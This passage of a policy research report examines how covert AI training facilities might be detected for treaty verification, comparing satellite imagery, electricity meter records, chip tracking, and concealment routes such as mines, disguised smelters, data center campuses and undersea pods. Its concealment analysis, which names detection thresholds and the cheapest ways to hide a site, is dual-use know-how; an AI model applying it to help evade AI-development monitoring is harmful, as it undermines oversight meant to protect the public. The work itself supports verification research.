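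At one minute each, examining images of the million buildings would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years for one analyst and a month for a hundred. Establishing what is inside the 10,000 flagged buildings would be harder, because many of them may be in a country that doesn't allow visits. Sharper images and business records might clear 95 percent of the 10,000, which would leave 500.

If an informant narrows the search to a county with 2,000 large buildings, the same classifier produces about 20 false alarms, which a small team can check in a few weeks. A method can therefore work well in searches that start from a tip and still be useless for scanning a country.

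### From 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100

False alarms increase steeply as the facility gets smaller, because more ordinary buildings share its features. Koopmanschap and Barten examine facility sizes in tenfold steps, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The table combines their account with what is typical of sites the size of the reference facility.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar |
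|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers | Other large data centers, some heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower array or large chiller plant | Factories, hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning condensers | Almost any commercial building |

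At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, the floor area of a supermarket, but give off 10 MW of heat. A cooling-tower array is unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. But nearly all of the country's roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings are below that size, so some 175,000 smaller buildings have a tower. Most of these towers are probably compact rooftop units rather than the tall arrays on the ground that a 10 MW site needs, so an analyst would have to judge the size of a tower as well as its presence.

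Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, manufacturers' standard designs instead use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that hospitals and hotels also have. About 3 percent of American commercial buildings have central chillers. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits inside a 12-meter container. One commercial container of this size has two to six cooling units, each connected to an outdoor condenser like an ordinary air conditioner's. Packaged air conditioners of similar capacity serve 43 percent of commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million.

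Detection gets harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents because the equipment changes, and sharper images wouldn't help much. Aircraft can photograph a chiller from the side at centimeter resolution, but hotels use the same kind of chiller. The argument also depends on owners choosing the most economical equipment. An owner willing to pay more could cool 10 MW with air-cooled chillers, and Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans even at much larger sizes.

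Power records follow the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two ranges, but their sources give no count.

The threshold is safer to state as 10 MW than as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Ten megawatts of facility power supports only about 4,900 to 5,700 H100s in the servers used at the reference facility, but 8,800 to 10,300 H100-equivalents with the hardware at Abilene. If performance per watt keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, a 10 MW site built three years from now would have about four times the computing capacity of one built today, with cooling equipment of the same size.

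### If the owner is hiding the site

These thresholds all assume that the owner doesn't try to hide the facility. Under that assumption, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are "mostly detectable" down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. With active concealment, they say, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they still consider it difficult to conceal one of 100,000.

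The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion in either direction. Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold on Clymer's work alone. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but not to set a lower limit. They also say they haven't investigated active concealment enough. Nobody has tested whether analysts can find a deliberately hidden 50,000-chip facility, so the range from 10,000 to 100,000 chips is a judgment.

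Small facilities are also hard to find with two methods that don't rely on how a building looks. One is to intercept a site's communications. The constant exchange of results during training stays on the internal network. Outside traffic, such as downloads of data and software or copies of the finished model, is modest and intermittent, and a project without an outside connection produces none. The other method is to record vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals near the site, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

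### Two weak signs can be better than one

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records. Each method can catch sites that the other misses, and the list of buildings that both flag is shorter than either list alone.

But an investigator can't get the full benefit of both at once. Suppose each method misses 30 percent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of a million ordinary buildings, and suppose that their errors are unrelated:

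| Rule for flagging a building | Hidden sites missed | Ordinary buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One method flags it | 30% | 10,000 |
| Either method flags it | 9% | 19,900 |
| Both methods flag it | 51% | 100 |

Checking every building that either method flags finds more of the hidden sites but doubles the number of false alarms. Checking only the buildings that both methods flag cuts the false alarms to 100 but misses half the sites. A sensible investigator would start with the buildings that both methods flag, then check those that only one method flags as time allows.

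The figure of 100 also depends on the errors being unrelated, and they often aren't. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two methods independent, but a satellite and an electricity meter respond to the same property of a building, even though they share no equipment. A cold-storage warehouse, for example, needs cooling day and night, so it has both large chillers and a flat load. If 30 percent of the buildings that look suspicious from above also have suspicious meter readings, the combined list has 3,000 false alarms rather than 100.

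Misses can be related too, and for a treaty that is more serious. Suppose images, meter records and informants each miss 30 percent of hidden sites. If the misses were unrelated, all three methods together would miss only 2.7 percent. But now suppose that one hidden site in five belongs to a capable government that defeats all three methods, and that each method misses 12.5 percent of the others. Each one still misses 30 percent overall:

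20% + 80% × 12.5% = 30%

But all three methods would now miss about 20 percent of the sites, because the same government causes nearly every failure. Adding a fourth method that this government can also defeat would barely lower that share.

Vapor, warm equipment and a flat electrical load all result from a facility's power use. The most useful additional sign is one with a different cause, such as a shipping record for transformers, an engineer's disappearance from public research or a purchase of 50,000 network cables. A supplier's invoice could expose a site even if its owner kept it small and cool.

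### Is physical search enough?

The answer depends on the size limit a treaty sets. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from several proposals. Some of these limits apply to a cluster's speed, and dividing them by Epoch AI's figure for the speed of an H100 gives roughly the following sizes in chips. A proposal that counts operations at a higher precision would allow about twice as many chips.

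| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 16 H100s | (no limit on speed) |
| *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues | about 50 H100-equivalents | about 5,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre | about 500 H100-equivalents | about 50,000 |

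A satellite search that can find 10 MW facilities is good enough for Aguirre's prohibition, at least when the owner isn't hiding the facility. It falls somewhat short of what Miotti's prohibition needs, and it is no use for any of the three monitoring limits. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, and a search that reliably finds 10,000 would have to be 625 times more sensitive to find them.

Epoch AI considers large sites more likely to become known than small ones because of their importance and physical footprint. That view fits its experience, but almost all of this experience is with companies that announce their projects, apply for permits and sell shares.

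Scher and Thiergart are more skeptical of search. They rate both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year. Infrared images might show that a building stays within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. But they doubt whether satellite images would identify the building as an AI data center.

Tracking chips from the factory onward avoids the problem of recognizing buildings, and its difficulty doesn't depend much on the size of the hidden facility. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave a handful of factories. If that worked, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began, to find chips already sold, though there are millions of these.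 Scher and Thiergart warn that a chip's owner could falsify its location by faking the satellite navigation signal or by tampering with the chip, since current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on both approaches. In it, the United States and China agree to put their chips in data centers that each side can inspect. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most existing chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and that customer records would lead investigators to the rest. The group estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of all chips.

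The remaining 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would be 303,000, about three times as many as in the reference facility. The total in the scenario is much larger. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the time, before accounting for the chance of detection. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. A search can therefore find nearly all the chips and still miss enough for a significant covert project.

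Baker and colleagues don't expect any one method to be sufficient, so they combine several. They would use satellite and aerial images, news reports and social media posts to find suspected sites, and inspections to determine what those sites are. They would also use documents from companies that supply the many specialized components data centers need besides chips. They want inspectors to compare declared data centers with their design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. This could reveal hidden rooms with undeclared computers, which a wide-area search would miss because the building is already declared.

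This approach deals best with the base-rate problem, because an inspection can clear a false alarm for good, but it also needs the most cooperation. Without an agreement that allows inspections, a state may instead want to deter its rival by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem. A threat works only if the state making it can tell that the project exists and roughly how far it has come. Physical search can partly establish that a project exists if its site is large, but it shows almost nothing about the project's progress, because a cluster draws similar power whether its model is mediocre or a breakthrough.

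The problem is less severe if a search can deter governments from building secret facilities without being certain to find them. A government may hesitate to spend $5.5 billion on a secret facility if it thinks a rival has an even chance of finding and disabling it. But that risk is less of a deterrent for a 10 MW site, which would cost around $300 million and be much less likely to attract attention.

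### An observer with every meter record

A national authority that holds every customer's meter readings can see power use directly, while a satellite analyst has to infer it from fans. Clouds and roofs also don't cause the authority to miss any building connected to the grid. Processing the data takes little computing. The United States has about 160 million electricity customers. If each meter records a value every 15 minutes, a year of readings is about 5.6 trillion numbers, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

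Total electricity use limits how many large customers there can be. American businesses and factories use about 280 gigawatts on average, so at most 28,000 of them can average 10 MW or more, and at most 280,000 can average 1 MW or more. The true numbers must be much lower, because small customers use a large share of the total. Commercial customers use about 160 gigawatts, enough for at most 1.6 million steady loads of 100 kW, so Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that millions of commercial customers are comparable with a 100 kW site is too high.

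A program could compare each of these loads with what the authority knows about the customer. A supermarket's consumption should rise when it opens and on hot days, and a factory's should fall during holidays. If a building registered as a furniture warehouse uses 1 MW at three in the morning, the program should flag it. If the program cleared 99 percent of 280,000 customers, 2,800 would remain. Ten inspection teams, each visiting one site per working day, would need a little over a year to inspect them. After that, the teams would have less work, because a customer that had passed would need another inspection only if its load or business changed.

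Such an authority could therefore plausibly aim to find facilities as small as 1 MW, one-tenth of the satellite threshold. However, the 99 percent figure is an assumption, and the program would also have to avoid clearing the secret site by mistake. At 100 kW, the same calculation gives up to 28,000 visits, which would take a hundred teams instead of ten.

Some facilities would still escape detection. A project could divide 10 MW among a hundred buildings, each with an ordinary-looking load. It could also draw power through a large customer's meter, where 1 MW would add only 2 percent to the consumption of a 50 MW factory. The authority would then need other records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post whose title refers to banks' anti-money-laundering checks, proposes a system that tracks key points in AI infrastructure to spot preparations for large training runs. An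 authority with such a system could link a factory's slightly higher consumption to a delivery of servers, even though neither would be suspicious alone.

If the government runs the secret project, it can delete the facility from the customer data before foreign inspectors receive the data. Inspectors could try to catch this by comparing the electricity that power stations produce with the sum of all meter readings. This would fail at the national level because the reference facility's 189 MW is about 0.04 percent of average American generation, while lines and transformers lose about 5 percent, and nobody knows that loss precisely enough to notice the difference. At a substation that delivers 400 MW, however, the missing customer would account for nearly half of the power. Inspectors would therefore need readings from individual substations, taken with instruments that the host government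 can't alter.

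## Can a large facility be buried, disguised or placed under the sea?

Substation readings could show inspectors that a district has a large, undeclared load, but the inspectors would still have to find the building that uses it. An owner could make that harder by putting the facility inside a mountain, disguising it or sinking it in the sea. The reference facility would take in the same amount of electricity and give off the same amount of heat in each case. The options differ in which signs they remove, keep or add, what they cost, how long they take and how large a facility they allow.

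In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine undersea facilities in detail and consider the sea the hardest of these routes. They cover mines and disguised buildings in only one paragraph, so their ranking needs checking against other evidence.

### Data centers inside mountains and mines

Companies already run underground data centers openly, mostly for security and cheap cooling. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* lists several in limestone caverns in the United States, one in a former fallout shelter in Texas and one in a former ammunition store in Norway. Such sites can be small. After an $11.5 million expansion, the Bluebird data center in Springfield, Missouri, had about 2,700 square meters of computer floor and 6 MW of generators, according to Converge Digest. That is about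 3 percent of the power the reference facility needs.

Lefdal, a former mine beside a Norwegian fjord, is much larger. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* describes 75 halls with 120,000 square meters of floor and a potential capacity of 200 MW, about what the reference facility needs. Lefdal opened in 2017 but has not reached that capacity. Capacity (2023) reports that a new 132-kilovolt grid connection raised its available power from 20 to 80 MW. BeBeez later reported that all 80 MW were in use and that the company hoped to add 200 MW. The headline of a 2026 Ground News summary of a local newspaper article, *Need more power to grow hoping for 120 MW in 2027*, gives a more modest target and suggests that electricity, rather than space in the mine, is limiting Lefdal's growth.

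Rock can hide much more than a roof can. Lefdal put its new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. It cools its servers with fjord seawater, so it doesn't need rows of cooling towers outside. An analyst who looks for cooling equipment and a substation, as Epoch AI does, would find little to measure, although Lefdal publishes its address and isn't trying to hide.

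The high-voltage line, tunnel entrances, access road and warm-water outlet are still outside. Lefdal hopes to send some of the warm water to a salmon hatchery. According to BeBeez, this would reuse 20 to 25 percent of the heat, so most of it would still have to go elsewhere.

### Why rock can't absorb the heat for long

Many mountains have enough rock to store the heat of a training run. Over 90 days, the reference facility would release about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules at its midpoint of 189 MW. A cubic meter of granite absorbs about 2.2 million joules for each degree it warms, so 23 million cubic meters, a cube about 280 meters on a side, could absorb all that heat while warming by 30 °C.

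The trouble is that heat moves through rock very slowly. In 90 days it gets only a few meters into the walls, and the rest of the mountain stays cold. Suppose the halls have the floor area of Lefdal and about 400,000 square meters of bare rock in their floors, walls and ceilings. Each square meter would then have to absorb about 470 watts. A standard formula gives the temperature at the surface of the rock:

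Temperature rise = (2 × heat flow ÷ conductivity) × √(diffusivity × time ÷ π)

Granite has a thermal conductivity of about 3 watts per meter per degree Celsius and a diffusivity (how fast heat spreads through it) of about 1.4 millionths of a square meter per second, so the walls would warm by 30 °C in less than six hours. If the operator held them at that temperature, after 90 days the rock would be absorbing only about 6 MW, or 3 percent of the facility's heat.

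The operator therefore has to bring the heat out of the mountain, which takes far more space with air than with water. The earlier estimate for dry cooling was 1,100 to 2,000 square meters of fan opening, so the exhaust alone would need 14 to 25 road tunnels, each with a cross-section of 80 square meters. If seawater is used instead and warms by 10 °C on its way through, a flow of 4.7 cubic meters per second is enough, and it fits in a pipe less than two meters wide.

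An observer looking for a buried facility of this size should therefore start near the sea, large lakes and big rivers. Farther from water, the facility would need large air shafts or outdoor cooling equipment, which the observer could see. According to TechTarget, heat and pollutants build up quickly in enclosed spaces, so even a water-cooled site needs elaborate ventilation.

### Signs of digging

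New halls produce a lot of broken rock. The 10 MW facility in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis fits into about 2,000 square meters, so 189 MW would need about 38,000. If the halls are 8 meters high:

38,000 m² × 8 m ≈ 300,000 m³ of solid rock

300,000 m³ × 2.7 tonnes per m³ ≈ 810,000 tonnes

That is about 32,000 truckloads of 25 tonnes. Broken rock takes up about 1.5 times the space of solid rock, so a heap 10 meters high would cover 4.5 hectares, or 450 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. At Lefdal's lower power density, the halls would need three times the floor area, and the heap would be three times as large.

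A heap of rock reveals digging but not its purpose, as with the tunnels at Fordow. Road tunnels, hydroelectric plants and mines produce the same heaps, and builders can use the rock for roads or harbors. Teague and colleagues expect that a state could present the digging as civil or mining work.

At a rough price of $200 to $400 per cubic meter, the digging would cost $60 to $360 million, at most 7 percent of the reference facility's $5.5 billion cost. The work might take one to three years, but the owner could wait to buy chips until the halls were nearly ready.

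Reusing an old mine avoids most of the digging, and TechTarget says it is significantly cheaper and faster than building above ground. But few mines have tens of thousands of square meters of dry, stable floor near both a strong power line and a large body of water. Mining authorities usually keep records of large mines, so inspectors could work through a list of candidates.

Radar satellites may detect excavation by comparing the timing of radio echoes from repeated passes, which shows whether the ground has moved. *Tunnels*, a page from Sixense, which sells this service, advertises measurements every few days that can detect movements of a few millimeters. The service monitors the ground around known tunnels, where engineers know what to look for. Digging deep halls in hard rock may barely move the surface, and forest or snow can spoil the measurement.

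*Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent* (Champion, Dahlke and colleagues) describes a US government project that tries to estimate the size and layout of an underground site from outside. The project combines seismic data, surface maps from before and after construction, and records of internet traffic routes. Comparing the maps could show, for example, how much a rock heap has grown. The researchers call this a "challenge case" because all the evidence is indirect.

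### Finding a finished tunnel

Tunnels are harder to detect once the digging stops. Sloan, Peterie and colleagues write in *Detecting clandestine tunnels using near-surface seismic techniques* that decades of attempts to find secret tunnels have had limited success, though they did detect a test tunnel by the way it scattered seismic waves. Detection is difficult elsewhere, according to the National Center for Physical Acoustics' *Seismic Tunnel Detection*, because a tunnel may be too small for the method to resolve, its shape is often irregular, and natural ground contains many other features that look unusual.

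Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory recently tried sending sound upward from below a tunnel. According to ASNT's *ORNL researchers detect tunnels sending sound upward*, surface sensors picked up a distinct lower-frequency signal as the waves bent around the tunnel. But the method requires a sound source beneath the suspected tunnel, which a foreign observer could hardly place at a guarded mountain.

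Much of this research focuses on narrow tunnels under borders and roads. An AI hall is far larger, so it should be easier to detect from directly above. A US research call on Zintellect, a portal for research fellowships, suggests using gravity gradiometry, which measures how gravity changes over short distances. If the 810,000 tonnes of rock were removed from a 10-hectare area at a depth of 100 meters, gravity above the center would be lower by about two parts in ten million. A good portable gravity meter can measure that, but natural variations in a mountain's density can change gravity by just as much. The observer would also have to carry the meter across the site.

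Running machinery can also reveal a buried facility. Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities* presents a prototype network of ground sensors, developed for the US military, that records the sound, vibration and electromagnetic signals of underground activity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such sensing especially helpful for buried sites, where cameras fail, but add that an owner could defeat it by damping the vibrations. A power line that enters a mountain with no active mine would probably be a better reason to investigate, since a buried facility needs as much electricity as one above ground.

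### Disguising a data center as a factory

Teague and colleagues think disguising a facility is even easier than building it underground. Trucks can bring the equipment in ordinary shipments, workers can come and go without surprising anyone, and the construction looks unremarkable. They accept that a finished site on land may be easier to detect than one underwater, but think construction is harder to hide at sea, which probably makes up for this.

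The reference facility's 12,500 servers weigh about 1,625 tonnes, or roughly 160 truckloads of 10 tonnes each. An aluminum smelter with the same power demand takes in that weight of raw material every two and a half days. Delivering the servers would therefore not look unusual at a busy factory, but the site would stand out afterwards because it would have too little traffic for a factory.

| What an observer could compare | Aluminum smelter using 189 MW | AI data center using 189 MW |
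|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | About 650 tonnes of alumina a day | Servers for some months, then few goods |
| Output | About 320 tonnes of metal a day | No goods |
| Staff | Several hundred | Perhaps 150 |
| Heat | Hot gas from the smelting cells | Warm air, vapor or warm water |

The staff figure for the data center comes from Lefdal, which expects to have 155 employees if it grows to 200 MW. American manufacturing uses very roughly 8 kW of electricity per worker, so a typical factory using 189 MW would employ more than 20,000 people. An observer could check for a workforce of that size by counting the cars in the parking lot. An ordinary assembly plant would therefore be a poor disguise, and the better options are mainly industries that use a lot of electricity per worker, such as smelting and chlorine production.

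Cooling is the hardest feature to reconcile with a cover story. Neither a furniture plant nor a smelter needs 126 large chillers. Thermal images like SatVu's could also show whether the equipment keeps running when the supposed factory is closed.

A real smelter on the same site would explain the trucks, the metal and the workers. To detect the data center, an inspector would have to compare the smelter's production with the site's power use. A smelter that draws 600 MW should make about 375,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. If the data center took 189 MW of that, the smelter could make only about 257,000 tonnes. Inspectors could notice the difference in sales records or rail traffic if they also had reliable meter readings, but without those they might think that the smelter was small.

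Baker and colleagues expect a disguised or underground site to cost more than an ordinary one and to involve more accomplices, any of whom could become an informant. Neither they nor Teague and colleagues give numbers. The extra cost could be small for a plain building, but a working smelter of the size in the table would add hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Hiding inside an ordinary data center campus

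A data center campus would disguise a training facility better than a factory would, because it would explain nearly all of the facility's signs. Neighbors and utilities expect a data center to have a substation, generators, cooling equipment, guards and a steady electrical load. An observer could easily find the campus but might not learn that one of its halls trains AI models, or for whom.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much can remain unclear at a well-known site. Epoch AI estimates that this Nebraska campus has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, with four models of Google's own chips. The reference facility would need 61 percent of that power. Epoch AI identifies Google as the owner but lists the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, only as a "speculative" user.

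There are also hundreds of possible hosts, most of which may do little AI work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, though the AI share has probably grown since then. Scher and Thiergart also think a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling equipment between AI and ordinary data centers, but they make this argument for clusters of about 5,000 chips.

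At the size of the reference facility, an owner would find it harder to pass off AI work as ordinary computing, because buildings with unusually dense cooling could stand out, as at Huawei's Horinger campus. Checking the cooling doesn't help if the owner openly runs AI there and lies only about which models the chips are training. Inspectors would then have to go inside and check the declared work against the chips' activity.

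### Computers in steel capsules

The sea can hide the buildings and replace the cooling towers. An underwater data center consists of sealed pods on the seabed, connected to the shore by power and data cables. Teague and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the pod is a strong steel cylinder filled with nitrogen, and pumps send seawater through heat exchangers behind the servers. In the other, the servers sit in an oil-like liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid carries heat to the pod's walls, which can be thinner because the liquid pushes back against the surrounding water.

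Microsoft tested the nitrogen design in Project Natick. In 2015 it placed one rack about 11 meters deep off California, where cooling used only 3 percent of the total power. From 2018 to 2020, a larger capsule with 864 servers ran 36 meters deep off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. It drew 240 kW, and fewer than 1 percent of its servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule contained no GPUs, which make a training cluster hot and hard to maintain. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024, according to Teague and colleagues.

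The Chinese company Highlander has gone further through its subsidiary HiCloud, also known as Hailanyun. It put its first commercial module in the sea off Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with about 400 servers, in February 2025. It hopes to have 100 modules there. Its newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly under water, began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 MW and should eventually reach 24 MW. In the type of server the reference facility uses, 2.3 MW would power only about 1,600 H100s.

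Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* reported in 2025 that the Shanghai project would open that September, but it opened eight months later. The article puts the cost at $223 million. If that covers all 24 MW, the cost is about $9 million per megawatt, close to the usual cost of a data center on land without its servers. If it covers only the 2.3 MW now running, the cost is about $97 million per megawatt. Teague and colleagues expect a large cost premium but don't estimate it.

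Two American companies, Subsea Cloud and NetworkOcean, have also announced pods of roughly 0.5 to 1 MW. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that Subsea Cloud is operating any. NetworkOcean had not deployed its test capsule, and two California agencies said the company lacked the necessary permits.

### From 2 megawatts to 200

Teague and colleagues consider whether a large training run could work under water, using the example of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that needs 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per pod, the cluster would need 75 to 100 pods, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed if spaced 15 to 30 meters apart. No one has independently verified a fully submerged 2 MW pod, and using 1 MW pods would double both the number of pods and the area.

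Powering and cooling an undersea facility would be easier than building its network. Submarine cables already carry a gigawatt or more, and the sea can absorb the heat. But Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 GPUs with 292 network switches, each of which needs precise cabling. Even the smallest layout of pods would be about 130 meters across, too far for the cheapest optical links to span.

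Repairs are the greatest obstacle to placing a facility under the sea. On land, technicians unplug faulty connectors, clean optical fibers and replace broken parts, but they can't do this inside a sealed pod without raising it. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have an interruption about every half hour.

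However, not every interruption needs a repair, because software can often restart a run or move the work to spare servers. Meta reported that its run needed significant manual intervention only three times, so the 419 interruptions are weak evidence that technicians would constantly have to reach the pods. Broken parts would still accumulate. In the worst case, every interruption would permanently disable a different server, and the cluster would lose about 20 percent of its 12,500 servers in 54 days and 34 percent in 90.

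An owner could install that many spare servers, but they would cost more than a billion dollars. Teague and colleagues agree that a state could use spare equipment instead of making repairs, though they expect serious delays. Natick's low failure rate is encouraging for an underwater project, but Teague and colleagues point out that nitrogen wouldn't prevent the optical link failures that trouble large AI clusters.

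### Warm water above the pods

Teague and colleagues next ask whether a satellite could detect the heat. They assume that in relatively stable seas the surface temperature naturally varies by about 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so a rise of less than 0.3 °C would be hard to notice. They then calculate how fast the water has to flow past the pods to keep the warming below that limit:

Current = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × warming × width × depth)

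200 MW ÷ (4.0 million J per m³ and °C × 0.3 °C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

The analysis assumes conditions that make the heat hard to hide, with a cluster only 100 meters wide and all its heat going into a layer of water 10 meters deep. Even so, it concludes that detection is unlikely in most open coastal waters, because currents there are usually well above 0.17 meters per second. In a calm lake or bay, it estimates that 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.68 °C if the heat mixed through 35 meters of water and by about 2.4 °C if the heat stayed in the top 10 meters.

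Measurements near real pods are consistent with moving water carrying heat away, but the sites were tiny. Microsoft's researchers found that water a few meters downstream of a Natick capsule was at most a few thousandths of a degree warmer. Highlander's subsidiary reported a rise of less than one degree around a test pod in the Pearl River.

The calculation assumes a constant current, but tidal currents slow down and reverse. If the water stood still for half an hour, 200 MW would warm the top 10 meters above a 1.7-hectare cluster by about 0.5 °C. Averaging many images would also make a small, fixed warm patch easier to distinguish from random changes. On the other hand, layers of warm surface water can keep the heat below, where a satellite can't detect it. So 0.17 meters per second is a useful guide to suitable waters but not a firm detection limit.

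Clouds and Landsat's coarse pixels are a problem at sea too. SatVu's new HotSat-2 has 3.5-meter pixels, but Teague and colleagues note that it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapor. That correction matters less if an analyst is only comparing a patch of water with the water around it. Satellites have tracked the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that station has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its warm water at the surface.

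### Listening for transformers

Sound from the pods would travel farther than their heat. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and Teague and colleagues estimate the combined sound at 127 to 147 decibels at one meter. An offshore wind turbine produces about 156 decibels on the same underwater scale. These figures aren't comparable with the noise of a chiller in air, because underwater decibels use a different reference level.

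A sensor could pick out the hum down to about 75 decibels, so the sound can lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. They use this formula for the loss in shallow water:

Loss in decibels = 15 × log<sub>10</sub>(distance in meters)

It gives a range of about 3 to 60 km, then narrows this to a more realistic 5 to 20 km because the seabed absorbs additional sound over long distances. The range is highly uncertain because the estimate of the source's strength could be wrong by 15 decibels either way. The estimate also assumes that the cable carries alternating current. A direct-current cable would require converters in or near the pods, and these could sound different.

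The US Navy's old submarine listening network wouldn't be much help in detecting the pods, because it relies on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound over long distances, and the pods would be in shallow water near the coast. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from shore, so a foreign state would probably have to place sensors inside them, secretly or by agreement.

A hum at 100 or 120 Hz doesn't identify a data center, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations also produce it. Inspectors could follow up with a small underwater vehicle that makes sonar images of the seabed. It would need only a few passes to cover the whole cluster, but the host country could detect it. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a treaty would have to explicitly allow such surveys, and that refusing one would itself be suspicious.

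### Few shipyards and cable ships

Teague and colleagues consider construction the best time to find an underwater site. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, and they assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pressure hulls. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables an underwater site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a radar satellite may still find a cable ship that switches off its transmitter.

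Radar and ordinary photographs cannot show a pod 35 meters down, but they could show unusual production at a shipyard, a cable ship at work or a crane barge that keeps returning to make repairs. The cable also needs a substation or a power plant at its shore end. Baker and colleagues add that a project might have to hire one of the few firms with experience of underwater data centers, and that firm's employees could report the project.

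These bottlenecks would restrict most countries more than China, which has its own submarine yards, cable ships and underwater data center company. A cable laid before monitoring began, or during work on an offshore wind farm, might also go unnoticed. The thin-walled design would make the pods easier to obtain if ordinary factories could build them.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a well-resourced state could probably train a large model under water, but that doing so would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed. They consider it a much harder way to evade a treaty than using a mine or a disguised building. The evidence that working at sea is difficult is fairly good, since the largest pods so far are tiny compared with the reference facility. The comparison with land is weaker because they didn't calculate the cost, heat or detectability of the land options.

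The table compares the options for a 189 MW site. The costs and delays are rough estimates and don't include those of a hidden power supply.

| Option | Signs it removes | Signs it keeps or adds | Extra cost | Extra delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground | Halls, transformers | Power line, heat outlet, entrances, excavated rock | $60 to $360 million for new halls | 1 to 3 years, less in an old mine | 80 MW at Lefdal, 200 MW planned |
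| Disguised as a factory | Appearance of a data center | Power use, cooling, missing goods and staff | Small, or hundreds of millions with a real factory | Little | Hundreds of MW in principle |
| Inside a data center campus | Visible difference from its neighbors | Power use, dense cooling | Small | Little | Hundreds of MW |
| Under the sea | Buildings, cooling towers | Shore connection, ships, underwater hum | Possibly over $1 billion for spare servers | Probably years | 2.3 MW near Shanghai |

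For a state that already has large data centers, a hall on an existing campus is the most practical of these options. It needs no excavation or special ships, and the campus can be as large as any openly built site. Satellite searches are also least useful against it, because analysts may have had the building on their list for years. A mine or a disguised factory would be more useful to a project that can't let inspectors enter any of its known data centers.

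## What could a project train while staying too small to find?

A small enough site may escape detection without being hidden in a mine, a fake factory or a pod on the seabed. On the limited public evidence, satellite searches become unreliable somewhere below 10 MW, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents with current hardware. How much a site that size can train depends on the speed of its chips, how well the software uses them and how long the run lasts.

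### Six months at 10 MW

An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit peak. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40 percent of that speed. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 15.8 million ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

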